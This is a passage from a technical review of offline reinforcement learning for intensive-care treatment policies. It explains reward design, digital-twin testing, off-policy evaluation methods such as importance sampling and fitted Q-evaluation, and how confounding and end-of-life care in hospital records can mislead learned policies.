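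However, their definition has a serious flaw because it gives a patient who dies after coming off the ventilator credit for the days in between. With a 28-day limit, a patient ventilated for 5 days who dies on day 25 gets 20 ventilator-free days, while one ventilated for 10 days who survives gets 18. The reward is therefore higher for the patient who died. Some other researchers use a definition that would give that patient zero.

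The conference version, *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL with Hybrid Actions* (2026), adds a multi-objective search for the reward, meant to balance the clinical aims more evenly. Yousuf and colleagues warn in the preprint that their policies can still propose unsafe settings if the records contain them.

### Testing policies on simulated patients

In *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested policies on digital twins, computer models of individual patients. A twin responds to whatever settings the policy chooses, so researchers can see the effect of a choice that no clinician made.

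The T-CQL policy learned from the records of 11,585 MIMIC patients on pressure-control ventilation, with a decision every two hours. It chooses PEEP, FiO2, breathing rate, the ratio of inhalation to exhalation time, and the pressure setting from 13,440 possible combinations. Like Fang and colleagues' sepsis model, it uses the patient's recent history instead of a single set of measurements. It processes that history with a Transformer, a neural network designed for sequences.

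T-CQL also varies the strength of CQL's penalty. If $u(s)$ is the network's uncertainty about a patient, the strength is

$$\alpha(s) = \alpha_0\, e^{\beta u(s)}$$

where $\alpha_0$ and $\beta$ are fixed numbers. The policy should therefore stay closer to clinicians' choices when it is less certain. But the program calculates $u$ from how much one of the network's outputs varies across the patient's recent history. A rapidly changing patient can produce a high $u$ even if the records contain many similar cases, while a stable patient with a rare condition may produce a low one. Training can also reduce its own loss by making that output constant, which sets $u$ to zero and returns the method to ordinary CQL, unless the program prevents this.

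The reward combines survival with improvements in APACHE II and driving pressure. In pressure control, the policy sets the driving pressure almost directly, so it can earn part of its reward just by lowering the pressure setting. The rest of the reward has to account for whether the patient still breathes adequately.

Yu and colleagues simulated 98 virtual patients, or "twins", using a model of the heart and lungs that calculates how air moves through the airways and how oxygen and carbon dioxide pass between lungs, blood and tissues. They drew the starting values, such as lung stiffness and airway resistance, from ranges calibrated on patients in Aachen, so each twin represents a realistic patient rather than a particular person.

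A policy had to keep arterial oxygen pressure at least 60 mm Hg, carbon dioxide pressure at most 60 mm Hg, and peak airway pressure at most 35 cm H2O. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of twins. The estimated returns come from fitted Q-evaluation, which uses recorded data.

| Policy | Estimated return from records | Twins within all limits | Twins with lower driving pressure |
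|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.46 | 43 of 98 | 37 of 98 |
| BCQ | 0.63 | 41 of 98 | 40 of 98 |
| DeepVent | 0.79 | 34 of 98 | 33 of 98 |
| T-CQL | 0.87 | 47 of 98 | 44 of 98 |

T-CQL met the limits 47.96% of the time and clinicians 43.88%, a difference of four twins. In the case most favourable to T-CQL, it succeeded in all 43 twins where the clinicians' policy did and in four others. If the two policies were equally good, four disagreements would all go the same way one time in eight, so this isn't strong evidence that T-CQL is better. (Each published rate equals a whole number of twins out of 98, although Yu and colleagues describe the rates as averages over five runs.)

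On recorded data, DeepVent's estimated return was well above the clinicians', but in simulation it met the limits in nine fewer twins than the clinicians did. Yu and colleagues interpret this disagreement as a weakness of evaluation from records. But the two tests also measure different things. A policy could improve long-term survival and still break a gas exchange limit, and we can't tell from the returns whether DeepVent did this.

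Simulation works well for finding immediate failures. Researchers can give the same digital twin two different treatments, repeat the test and try dangerous settings without hurting anyone. Because they assign the treatments themselves, they also avoid one of the main problems with patient records, which is that sicker patients tend to receive more intensive care. A policy that lets carbon dioxide rise steeply in a well-tested simulator needs investigation before anyone uses it on a patient.

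Passing the simulation is much weaker evidence about survival. The heart and lung model doesn't cover lung injury, which develops over days and can affect other organs, or infections and poor sedation, which may determine the outcome. It also doesn't produce the kidney function, electrolyte and blood count values that T-CQL takes as inputs, so the researchers have to get them elsewhere or keep them fixed as the patient changes. If real patients differ from the calibrated ranges, all 98 twins may be wrong in the same way.

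### When a setting in the safe range is wrong

Several of these studies support their policies by showing that most recommendations fall within accepted ranges. This check catches a tidal volume of 15 mL/kg, but it doesn't show that 6 mL/kg is right for a given patient.

The pressure needed for a breath depends on compliance, the volume by which the lungs expand for each unit of pressure. In volume control,

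$$\text{driving pressure} = \frac{\text{tidal volume}}{\text{compliance}}$$

A tidal volume of 6 mL/kg is 420 mL for a patient with an ideal body weight of 70 kg. If the patient's compliance is 50 mL per cm H2O, the driving pressure is 8.4 cm H2O. If disease has reduced compliance to 20 mL per cm H2O, the same breath requires a driving pressure of 21 cm H2O, well above the limit of about 15 that Peine and colleagues cite. Staying within that limit would require a breath of at most 300 mL, or 4.3 mL/kg. VentAI and DeepVent had neither compliance nor airway pressure among their inputs, so they might have chosen the same tidal volume at either compliance.

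Researchers also disagree about which ranges to reward. IntelliLung rewards an oxygen saturation of 88–96%. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) rewards 94–98%. The first system therefore rewards a saturation of 90% and the second penalizes it, while at 97% the reverse is true.

Staying close to clinicians' choices doesn't ensure gentler ventilation either. Liu and colleagues used BCQ to train a policy, EZ-Vent, on 21,595 eICU patients and tested it on 5,105 from MIMIC-IV. It recommended low PEEP and high tidal volumes more often than clinicians did. Liu and colleagues suggest that the usual strategy of higher PEEP and lower tidal volumes may not suit every patient. The reward could also explain the result, because it covered survival, oxygen saturation and blood pressure but not airway pressure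 or lung injury. High PEEP can lower blood pressure, so a policy may learn to avoid it, and nothing in the short-term reward discourages high tidal volumes.

VentAI and DeepVent also differ on PEEP, although both used MIMIC-III and the same set of PEEP levels. VentAI moved patients from PEEP below 5 to between 5 and 9, while DeepVent kept most at 5 or below. Both teams cited clinical research to support their policy's choices. A range that includes both policies' choices can't determine which patients need higher or lower PEEP.

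Comparing the overall distribution of settings can also miss whether a policy gives the right settings to the right patients. Suppose doctors use tidal volumes of 6 mL/kg for patients with stiff lungs and 8 mL/kg for the same number of patients with healthier lungs. A policy that swaps the two volumes produces exactly the same distribution. In Yousuf and colleagues' study, the policies' tidal volumes looked similar to clinicians' overall, but EDAC's choices fitted individual patients' records far less well than IQL's.

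A policy can also satisfy fixed limits by using the same settings whatever the patient's condition. One that always gives 6 mL/kg, PEEP of 5 and 50% oxygen would pass every check on its settings. Liu and colleagues evaluated a policy that gave every patient the most common combination of settings. On MIMIC-IV, it was estimated to do slightly better than physicians on time in the target oxygen range (40.9% against 40.5%) and blood pressure range (38.5% against 37.1%), but its estimated mortality was higher (32.0% against 30.6%).

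A policy that does too little is easier to detect when its limits rule out both too much and too little treatment. A very low pressure setting would meet Yu and colleagues' limit on airway pressure, but in a patient who needs stronger breaths, it would violate the limit on carbon dioxide.

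## Estimating a policy's effect without trying it

The survival figures for the AI Clinician, DeepVent and the other policies trained on records are estimates. Doctors treated every patient in those records, and nobody knows how the same patients would have done under a different policy. Off-policy evaluation estimates those outcomes from the care the patients received. Researchers reweight the recorded patients, fit Q-values for the new policy, or simulate patients with a model built from the records.

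### Reweighting recorded patients

Importance sampling gives more weight to patients whose doctors did what the new policy would have done. Suppose doctors give a vasopressor to 25% of patients in some state, and a new policy would give it to all of them. The estimate counts each patient who received it four times, to also represent three similar patients who didn't, and gives the patients who didn't receive it zero weight.

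Over a series of decisions the ratios multiply. In Gottesman and colleagues' formula, with the symbols used here, patient $i$ has the weight

$$w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(s_t, a_t)}{\pi_b(s_t, a_t)}$$

and the estimated value of the policy, over $n$ patients with returns $G_i$, is

$$\hat{V}_{IS} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, G_i$$

The weighted estimate is correct on average under three conditions. Doctors must sometimes have given each treatment that the policy might give. The researchers must have the right behaviour policy $\pi_b$, which they can only estimate. And the state must include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Otherwise, the matching patients may differ from the rest in ways the weights don't correct.

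A single estimate of a policy's effect can be far off. Suppose a policy is deterministic, meaning it always recommends the same treatment in a given state, and doctors choose that treatment with probability 0.8 at each of 18 decisions. A patient whose care matches the policy at every decision gets a weight of $1/0.8^{18} = 55.5$, and everyone else gets zero. About 18 of 1,000 patients would match. If 18 match and 15 of them survive, the estimated survival rate is 15 × 55.5 / 1,000, or 83%. If 25 match and 21 survive, the estimate is 117%.

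Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

$$\hat{V}_{WIS} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The 117% then becomes 21/25, or 84%. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) describes this version as biased but consistent, meaning it can be off on average in small samples but approaches the true value as the data grow. The estimated survival rate can no longer be impossible, but it can still be very uncertain. With 15 survivors among 18 matching patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from 59% to 96%.

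Small samples also skew the estimate towards short stays. If each decision has a 0.8 chance of matching the policy, all decisions match for 51% of patients with three decisions, but for only 1.8% of patients with 18. Long-stay patients who match get larger weights, which corrects for this on average. But among 100 long-stay patients there is a 16% chance that none match, and the estimate then describes only people who left intensive care quickly.

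### How many patients the estimate rests on

The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted patients would carry as much information as the weighted ones. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, uses the standard formula:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If 18 patients have equal weights and the rest have zero, the effective sample size is 18. If one patient has a weight of 10, ten others have a weight of 1, and the rest have zero, it is $20^2/110 \approx 3.6$, even though 11 patients contribute.

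For a deterministic policy that makes a decision every four hours over 72 hours (18 decisions), the number changes sharply with how often doctors agree with the policy. The table assumes that agreement at each step is independent of agreement at the others.

| Agreement at each step | Patients per 1,000 who match throughout | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.004 | 262,144 |
| 0.80 | 18 | 56 |
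| 0.90 | 150 | 6.7 |
| 0.95 | 397 | 2.5 |

If the probability that doctors agree with the policy is 0.5 at each step, researchers would need about 262,000 patients to expect one match. Shorter steps add factors to the product, but doctors may agree with a policy more often over one hour than over four. Sun and Tang list off-policy evaluation among the things that step size can affect.

Gottesman and colleagues found the same problem in real data. They trained a sepsis policy much like the AI Clinician and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 patients had a weight above zero, and their stays lasted 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for the whole group. The unweighted estimates fell outside the possible range of −100 to +100 by many orders of magnitude, which they treat as a warning sign for the weighted estimates too.

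In the stroke study, 44,894 patients gave an effective sample size of 93.6, or 0.21% of the data, and the largest weight was $9.8 \times 10^{14}$. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* cites a common rule of thumb that the effective sample size should be at least 10% of the data.

A policy that stays close to what clinicians do is therefore both safer and easier to evaluate. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*. Their policy decided once a day, for up to eight days, whether a patient should get a loop diuretic, a drug that removes excess fluid through the kidneys. They sorted patients into 60 states, and the policy left the decision to the doctors in the 36 states where the choice made little difference to the estimated outcome.

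| Policy | Test patients | Effective sample | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, learned policy (Gottesman and colleagues) | 3,855 | 25 | 0.6% |
| Sepsis, doctors' most common choice (Gottesman and colleagues) | 3,855 | 167 | 4.3% |
| Stroke (*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*) | 44,894 | 93.6 | 0.2% |
| Diuretics (Lee, Tang and colleagues) | 6,805 | 3,168 | 47% |

The sepsis figures count every patient with a nonzero weight, so the formula would give the same number or a lower one. The policy in the second row always picks the treatment doctors chose most often. This is as close to practice as a deterministic policy can get, yet it matches the treatment given to fewer than one patient in 20.

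Without the option of leaving decisions to doctors, no candidate diuretic policy had an effective sample size of at least 10% of the validation data. The policy with that option differed from what doctors did on about 7% of patient-days in the test data, which left it little room to improve outcomes. Estimated mortality fell from 6.2% to 5.7%, and the 95% interval for the reduction, −0.03 to 1.05 percentage points, just includes zero.

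Gottesman and colleagues suggest another way to raise the number, which is to evaluate a policy that spreads its recommendation over several treatments. They point out that doctors would probably choose among a few ranked options anyway. But the estimate would not apply to a hospital that always followed the top recommendation.

### Fitting Q-values for the new policy

Fitted Q-evaluation doesn't need patients whose care matched throughout. It learns the Q-values of a fixed policy $\pi$ by repeated regression:

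$$Q_k = \arg\min_f \sum_{(s,a,r,s') \in \mathcal{D}} \Big( f(s,a) - r - \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(s',a')\, Q_{k-1}(s',a') \Big)^2$$

Fitted Q evaluation works like Q-learning, but it updates each Q-value using the treatment the policy would choose next instead of the treatment with the highest Q-value. The policy's estimated value is the average Q-value of the treatments it would choose in the states where patients start. The method uses every recorded decision, including those of patients whose later treatment differed from the policy's choices, so its estimates vary much less than importance-weighted estimates. It requires a state that satisfies the Markov assumption, a function $f$ flexible enough to represent the true Q-values, and records of patients who received the policy's chosen treatments in the states it would reach.

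When the records lack those treatments, the error from the earlier example recurs. Two of 1,000 patients received the high dose and both survived, so fitted Q-evaluation estimates a 100% survival rate for a policy that always gives the high dose. Weighted importance sampling gives the same estimate, but its effective sample size of 2 shows how little data supports it, whereas fitted Q-evaluation doesn't produce an effective sample size.

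Evaluation can also repeat errors made in training. If lucky outcomes in the records caused the learning algorithm to overrate a treatment, a second network fitted to the same records will probably overrate it too. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) fits its evaluation networks separately from the one that selects treatments, and trains three of them from different random starting points. This protects against errors specific to one network, but all of them still learn from the same 4,043 training patients and therefore from the same chance outcomes.

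Doubly robust estimators combine predicted values with weights. For a single decision, Yu and Huang give the form

$$\hat{V}_{DR} = \hat{V}(s) + \frac{\pi(s,a)}{\pi_b(s,a)} \big( r - \hat{R}(s,a) \big)$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the predicted reward and $\hat{V}$ its average under the new policy. If the prediction is 90% survival on a vasopressor and only 80% of the patients who received it survived, the second term lowers the estimate by 10 points. But the correction comes from the matching patients, so when there are few of them it is unreliable.

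Gottesman and colleagues show that the choice of estimator can change a conclusion. Their learned policy seemed to do better than the physicians under a weighted doubly robust estimate. When they used weighted importance sampling without a model, that lead disappeared, and the policy of never giving any fluid or vasopressor seemed to be the best.

### Simulating patients from the records

Model-based evaluation estimates how patients respond to treatment and lets the policy treat simulated ones. With patients sorted into groups, Choudhary and colleagues estimate the transition probabilities by counting:

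$$\hat{p}(s,a,s') = \frac{C(s,a,s')}{C(s,a)}$$

Here $C(s,a)$ is the number of times doctors gave treatment $a$ in state $s$, and $C(s,a,s')$ is the number of those times the patient's next state was $s'$. Putting $\hat{p}$ into the Bellman equation for $\pi$ gives an estimate of the policy's value. The estimate has low variance, but it is only as accurate as the model is in the states the policy leads patients to.

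The model-based estimate was far too optimistic in Gottesman and colleagues' data. With 21% mortality, an average stay of 13 steps and a discount factor of 0.95, the physicians' policy was worth about $0.95^{13} \times (79 - 21) = 30$. The model-based estimate for one policy was 70, although the value would be only 51 if every patient survived a stay of average length. To reach 70, every patient would have to survive and leave after about seven steps.

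Researchers usually check a model by running the clinicians' policy through it. Komorowski and colleagues did this with the AI Clinician's model, simulating 2.5 million courses of treatment. Predicted mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the records, and the average stay was 14.5 steps, compared with 14.4. This is good evidence that the model reproduces the care in the records, but much weaker evidence about the AI Clinician's own policy, because that policy would send patients through transitions that the records may contain only a few times.

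A model can also match recorded mortality without reproducing the course of illness. In ICU-Sepsis, the clinicians' policy gives 78% survival, close to the 77% in the data, but simulated stays average 9.2 steps, compared with 13.3 for recorded stays.

### Matching on similar patients

Lee, Mahendra and Aswani (2025), in *Matching-Based Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning Applied to Mechanical Ventilation*, simulate patients without sorting them into groups. They used 10,739 periods of ventilation from MIMIC-III, in four-hour steps, with 196 combinations of tidal volume, PEEP and FiO2. Like Yan and colleagues' patient model, theirs predicts the next state from similar recorded patients on similar settings, here as a weighted average:

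$$\hat{s}' = \frac{\sum_i K_i\, s'_i}{\sum_i K_i + 0.001}$$

The weight $K_i$ increases as recorded decision $i$ gets closer to the simulated one, and is zero beyond a set distance. Repeating this step produces a whole course of treatment that a clinician can read, with oxygen levels instead of an abstract value.

Patients must also have similar scores on a measure that predicts death within 90 days from ten features, such as SOFA and urine output. Lee, Mahendra and Aswani call this a propensity score, a term that normally means the probability of receiving a treatment. They intend it to reduce the influence of unrecorded differences between patients, but it is calculated from recorded features. It also separated survivors from patients who died only modestly (0.658 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

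They compared behaviour cloning, CQL and decision trees, with and without a penalty for aggressive settings. The table shows part of the results.

| Policy | Stays ending with oxygen saturation of 95% or above | Steps with FiO2 of 60% or more | Steps with tidal volume of 10 mL/kg or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 98.1% | 25.6% | 24.2% |
| CQL, no penalty | 99.0% | 37.7% | 15.6% |
| CQL, penalty | 99.9% | 11.8% | 0.8% |
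| Tree, no penalty | 100% | 99.3% | 0.9% |
| Tree, penalty | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |

One tree gave high oxygen almost all the time and the other never did, yet nearly all their simulated patients ended up well oxygenated. Perhaps the setting hardly mattered for this group, since only 13% started at or below 95%. But the method may also be unable to detect the difference, so these results can't show that withholding high oxygen is harmless. Averaging over similar patients smooths out sudden drops in oxygen, and each average then becomes the starting point for the next prediction. If no recorded patient is close enough, the formula returns zero for every feature, which on a standardised scale describes an average patient.

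The evaluation methods also ranked the policies differently. Fitted Q-evaluation ranked the CQL policies above the trees, weighted importance sampling rated CQL without the penalty especially low, and the matching method ranked policies trained with the penalty higher. Lee, Mahendra and Aswani consider this last result clinically sensible. But it doesn't show that the matching method is accurate, because the reward subtracts points for aggressive settings, so a policy that avoids them scores better whatever happens to the patient.

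Such disagreements are common. *Position* (2024), a paper that calls for a critical reassessment of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis data. The algorithms' results changed substantially with the metric and with how the researchers defined the decision problem, and random treatment sometimes scored higher than the learned policies.

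### Costs are estimates too

All these formulas can also estimate a policy's expected cost if each patient's return is replaced with the total recorded cost. The same conditions and weaknesses apply. So when a study trains a policy on patient records and reports that it meets a cost limit, that result is an estimate.

Suppose the limit is 1 hour of dangerously low blood pressure per patient. Among 1,000 patients, 18 were treated as the policy recommends at every step, and they average 0.8 hours with a standard deviation of 2 hours. The average is below the limit, but its 95% interval extends to about 1.7 hours. Bringing the upper end below 1 hour would take about 384 matching patients. Finding that many would require records from about 21,000 patients if doctors agree with the policy 80% of the time at each step, or fewer than 1,000 if they agree 95% of the time.

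Rare harms are harder to estimate. If the policy would cause a cardiac arrest in 1% of patients, there is an 83% chance that none of the 18 had one, in which case the estimated cost is zero.

Some costs can be calculated without weights. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) tests policies on data from Drink Less, a behavioural trial that assigned its interventions at random. It adds up each policy's cost from the states recorded for each participant. In a hospital, the same approach could count how often a policy would give a high dose in recorded states, but not hours of low blood pressure, because those depend on how patients respond to the doses. The trial's treatment probabilities were also known, so no weight exceeded 2.375 and the effective sample size of the selected policy was 58.9% of the decision points. In hospital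 records, treatments are not assigned at random and their probabilities are unknown.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Komorowski and colleagues estimated the AI Clinician's value by weighted importance sampling. Jeter and colleagues criticised the work in 2019, and the AI Clinician team's reply summarises their main points. In most of Jeter and colleagues' repeated analyses, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the clinicians' policy. They argued that the distortion behind this result had also inflated the AI Clinician's score.

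Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the no-drug result was an artefact, because the method evaluates that policy only on patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. But they denied that this affected the AI Clinician, which gives vasopressors more often than doctors do. They wrote that a strong bias towards untreated patients would make the AI Clinician mostly recommend no treatment. They also argued that the clinicians' policy is closer to giving no drugs than the AI Clinician is, yet it had the lowest value of the three policies. Finally, they objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors.

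The reply makes it unlikely that the AI Clinician scored well simply by resembling no treatment, but it doesn't show that the score is reliable. The patients who match a policy can be unusually low-risk for other reasons, such as a short stay, as the 25 patients in Gottesman and colleagues' test were. The argument about the AI Clinician's recommendations rests on a confusion between training and evaluation. Its doses came from a transition model, so a bias in importance sampling would raise its estimated value without changing the doses, except through the choice among 500 trained versions. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that the method and its confidence intervals may be biased, and that off-policy evaluation is very difficult.

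Gottesman and colleagues' 2018 paper tests a different policy from the AI Clinician's, although it is sometimes taken as a criticism of the AI Clinician. Komorowski, Celi and Faisal of the AI Clinician team co-wrote the paper, so they had described the no-drug artefact months before the AI Clinician appeared in print. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) notes that other sepsis researchers have also found the artefact, with the same evaluation methods they use to justify learned policies.

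### Mortality plotted against disagreement

The AI Clinician team also plotted mortality against the gap between the doses patients received and the doses the model recommended. The plot was U-shaped, with the lowest mortality where the two matched. This pattern looks like direct evidence that the recommendations are right.

Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plot for their learned policy, a policy that picks doses at random, and one that never treats anyone. All three showed the U shape, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable.

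For example, suppose 10% of patients who receive no vasopressor die, compared with 20% of those on 0.1 µg/kg/min and 50% of those on 1.0 µg/kg/min. For a policy that never treats, the difference between the actual and recommended dose is the actual dose, so mortality rises from 10% where doctors agreed with the policy to 50% where they departed from it most. The plot makes it look as if the drug should be withheld from everyone, because sicker patients get more of it. Fang and colleagues' score favoured low doses for the same reason.

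A policy that recommends 0.05 for everyone produces almost the same plot, because the differences shift by only 0.05 on a scale that runs to 1.0. Most learned policies also produce a similar plot, because most recorded doses are small and three of the usual four dose levels above zero therefore lie close to zero. Only recommendations of the highest level move the curve much. Dividing the range into equal widths instead would put nearly all patients in the first few levels and leave very few of the sickest in the others. Gottesman and colleagues advise against such evaluation measures altogether.

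### Choosing the best of many policies

Researchers usually train several policies, using different rewards, settings and state definitions, and report the one with the highest estimated value. That estimate is too high on average, for the same reason that the highest Q-value is.

Even one method can produce many candidate policies. When Gottesman and colleagues reran their clustering algorithm from different random starting points, with the same patients and 100 groups each time, the resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatments.

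Yu and Huang compared seven sepsis policies that differed in their rewards. Estimated mortality ranged from 11.3% to 17.2%, against 14.5% for clinicians. If all seven were in fact no better than clinicians and the estimates had independent errors of 0.6 points, the largest margin of error in their results, the lowest estimate would average about 13.7%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain 11.3%. But those margins don't include errors in the evaluation method, which could favour some policies over others.

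The usual remedy is to choose a policy using one set of patients and report its result on another. Lee, Tang and colleagues scored every combination of settings on ten random divisions of the 2015–2018 admissions, retrained with the best combination on all of those admissions, and evaluated the resulting policy on patients from 2019. When they reduced the procedure to a single division and a single state definition, the worst resulting policy had an estimated mortality of 7.5%, compared with 6.2% for the clinicians and 5.7% with the full procedure.

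Costs should also be estimated on data that was not used for tuning. CQL used high oxygen at 3.5% of steps when Lee, Mahendra and Aswani were tuning their penalties, but at 11.8% in their final comparison. Selection may explain part of the increase, since they had searched for settings that kept aggressive treatment rare.

The AI Clinician team kept the best of 500 policies and then tested it on patients from other hospitals. This was a fair test of whether the policy had scored best by luck, but new patients don't remove an error that the evaluation method makes every time. If weighted importance sampling favours policies whose matching patients have short stays, it will do so at the other hospitals as well.

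## How records mislead: hidden causes, timing and other hospitals

The evaluation methods in the previous section assume that the recorded state is complete and that each treatment is matched to the patient's state when the doctor chose it. Hospital records often violate both assumptions. Keeping the learned policy close to clinicians' practice gives limited protection, because these errors affect common treatments as well as rare ones.

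### A helpful drug that looks harmful

Confounding often arises in intensive care because doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, who are also more likely to die. Suppose 1,000 patients in septic shock have the same recorded state. Doctors can see that 400 are sicker, with cold, mottled skin, but the records have no field for this. The doctors give a drug to 80% of the sicker patients and 10% of the others, and the drug helps both groups.

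| Patients | Given the drug | Survived | Not given the drug | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sicker (400) | 320 | 160 (50%) | 80 | 32 (40%) |
| Less sick (600) | 60 | 54 (90%) | 540 | 459 (85%) |
| All, as recorded | 380 | 214 (56%) | 620 | 491 (79%) |

If everyone received the drug, 74% of the 1,000 patients would survive, compared with 67% if nobody did, so the drug raises survival by 7 percentage points. But an algorithm has only the last row, in which the drug seems to lower survival by 23 points.

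Q-learning would produce a policy that withholds the drug from everyone, and would predict 79% survival, compared with 70.5% under the doctors. Actual survival would fall to 67%. Importance sampling would also estimate 79%, because it assumes that the untreated patients resemble the treated ones. The error would remain even with records of a million such patients, although the estimate would be more precise.

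If the state included skin condition, the program could compare patients with the same skin condition and find the benefit. Researchers can add any measurement the hospital stores, but much of a doctor's judgement never enters the chart. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI tools for sepsis care, calls the assumption of no unmeasured confounding "rarely true".

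### Why closeness only limits the damage

Most of the restrictions from the earlier sections would let the policy withhold the drug. Doctors gave it to 38% of patients and withheld it from 62%, so both choices pass any reasonable threshold in batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ). Both also far exceed SPIBB's minimum patient count, so SPIBB would switch everyone to no drug. Its guarantee of doing about as well as clinicians wouldn't hold here, because it assumes the state is complete.

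Conservative Q-learning (CQL) would make the error slightly worse. With a uniform $\mu$, its penalty lowers the drug's value by $0.32\alpha$ and raises the value of withholding it by $0.19\alpha$, because withholding is the more common choice. No value of $\alpha$ would make CQL recommend the drug.

A limit on the total change reduces the harm, but the policy still changes practice in the wrong direction. If the policy may lower the drug's share by at most 10 percentage points, from 38% to 28%, survival falls to 69.0% instead of 67%.

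Even behaviour cloning does worse than the doctors it copies. It gives the drug to 38% of patients but can't distinguish the sicker ones, so 69.7% survive, compared with 70.5% under the doctors. A doctor supervising the policy could close some of that gap by overriding it for patients with mottled skin.

Cost estimates have the same weakness. If sicker patients have more hours of irregular heart rhythm regardless of treatment, a drug given mostly to them will appear to cause those hours, and a cost limit could then forbid the drug even though it is harmless.

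### When doctors stop treatment

End-of-life care can produce a particularly dangerous pattern in the records. As a dying patient's lactate rises, the family and doctors may decide on comfort care, and staff then stop the vasopressor. The chart shows severe shock followed by a lower dose, the opposite of what guidelines recommend when doctors are trying to save the patient.

*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) examined whether policies learn this pattern as a treatment rule. The paper cites research in which the share of patients who died in intensive care after doctors withdrew life support ranged from 0% to 84%. Its MIMIC-III data had no labels separating comfort care from recovery.

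MedDT, a sequence model, imitates clinicians' doses and uses earlier doses as an input. HCT-RL, also a sequence model, doesn't use earlier doses. It combines conservative Q-learning (CQL) with weights meant to reduce the influence of doses that reflect habit instead of the patient's physiology. MedDT looked better on standard measures. Its mean squared error in predicting clinicians' doses was 0.0098, against 0.0742 for HCT-RL, and its estimated value under fitted Q-evaluation was 65.3, against 63.4.

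Ren and Liao then changed the lactate values of test patients and left everything else as recorded. As lactate rose, HCT-RL increased treatment by about 10%. MedDT reduced it by about 15% at moderate to high levels, and by less at the most extreme levels. In another test, they lowered blood pressure, first alone and then with a rising heart rate and lactate. HCT-RL raised the vasopressor dose more steeply in the second case, while MedDT responded almost identically in both.

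This kind of audit can reveal a reversed response that the usual scores miss. The audit gives weaker evidence that comfort care caused the reversal, because nobody could identify the patients whose doctors had stopped treatment. The lactate test also combined fluid and vasopressor into one measure, so it doesn't show which of the two fell.

HCT-RL may behave better simply because one part of its training gives stopped treatments little influence, rather than because of its weights. That part counts decisions 21 times as heavily when the dose is above 0.01 as when little or no drug is given. The weights are calculated from the recorded state, so they can't adjust for a goal of care that the state omits.

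Researchers can instead exclude patients from whom doctors withdrew treatment, as the AI Clinician team did. This requires a reliable record of the decision. It also leaves the policy with no basis for treating such patients, so the policy should not be used for them.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Records alone can't show how much confounding remains. Sensitivity analysis instead calculates how the conclusion would change if a hidden factor of a given strength existed. A common measure of strength is $\Gamma$, the most by which the hidden factor can multiply or divide the odds of treatment:

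$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{\text{odds of treatment, given the state and the hidden factor}}{\text{odds of treatment, given the state alone}} \;\le\; \Gamma$$

With $\Gamma = 1$ there is no hidden confounding. In the example, the odds of receiving the drug are 0.38/0.62 = 0.61 overall and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for the sicker patients. The second is 6.5 times the first, so $\Gamma$ has to be at least 6.5 to allow for what the doctors saw.

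Researchers estimate how the untreated patients would have done on the drug by reweighting the treated patients to represent them. Each weight can be anywhere between $1/\Gamma$ and $\Gamma$, as long as the weights average 1. Giving survivors as much weight as possible produces the highest survival consistent with the records, and giving them as little as possible produces the lowest. Researchers reweight the untreated patients in the same way to estimate how the treated patients would have done without the drug.

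| Γ | Survival if everyone gets the drug | Survival if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 79% |
| 2 | 39–70% | 71–83% |
| 3 | 33–74% | 63–84% |
| 6.5 | 27–79% | 54–86% |

Up to $\Gamma = 2$, withholding the drug still looks better in every case. The ranges begin to overlap at about 2.1, the ratio of the recorded death rates (44% with the drug and 21% without). Beyond that, the records aren't enough to tell whether the drug helps. Someone who knows the hospital then has to judge whether an unrecorded sign could have doubled the odds of treatment.

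A learning algorithm can use such ranges to choose the policy with the best worst case. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) tested a method of this kind after removing diastolic blood pressure from the training data to create a hidden cause. The method found better policies than its competitors except at very small values of $\Gamma$, where it offers almost no protection against hidden confounding. An earlier method, which changes a baseline policy only when the worst case is an improvement, quickly returned to the baseline as $\Gamma$ grew. In the drug example, it would keep the doctors' practice once $\Gamma$ passed 2.1, which avoids the harm but gains nothing from the records.

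Choosing $\Gamma$ is the hardest part. *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) used a sepsis simulator in which some patients had diabetes, but the algorithm's data omitted this. Ignoring the confounding gave inaccurate policy values, with much larger errors for the diabetic patients. Estimating how strongly the hidden condition could matter for each state and treatment reduced the errors. The researchers could check this estimate only because they had hidden the diabetes themselves, and they averaged the results over just ten simulated courses of treatment.

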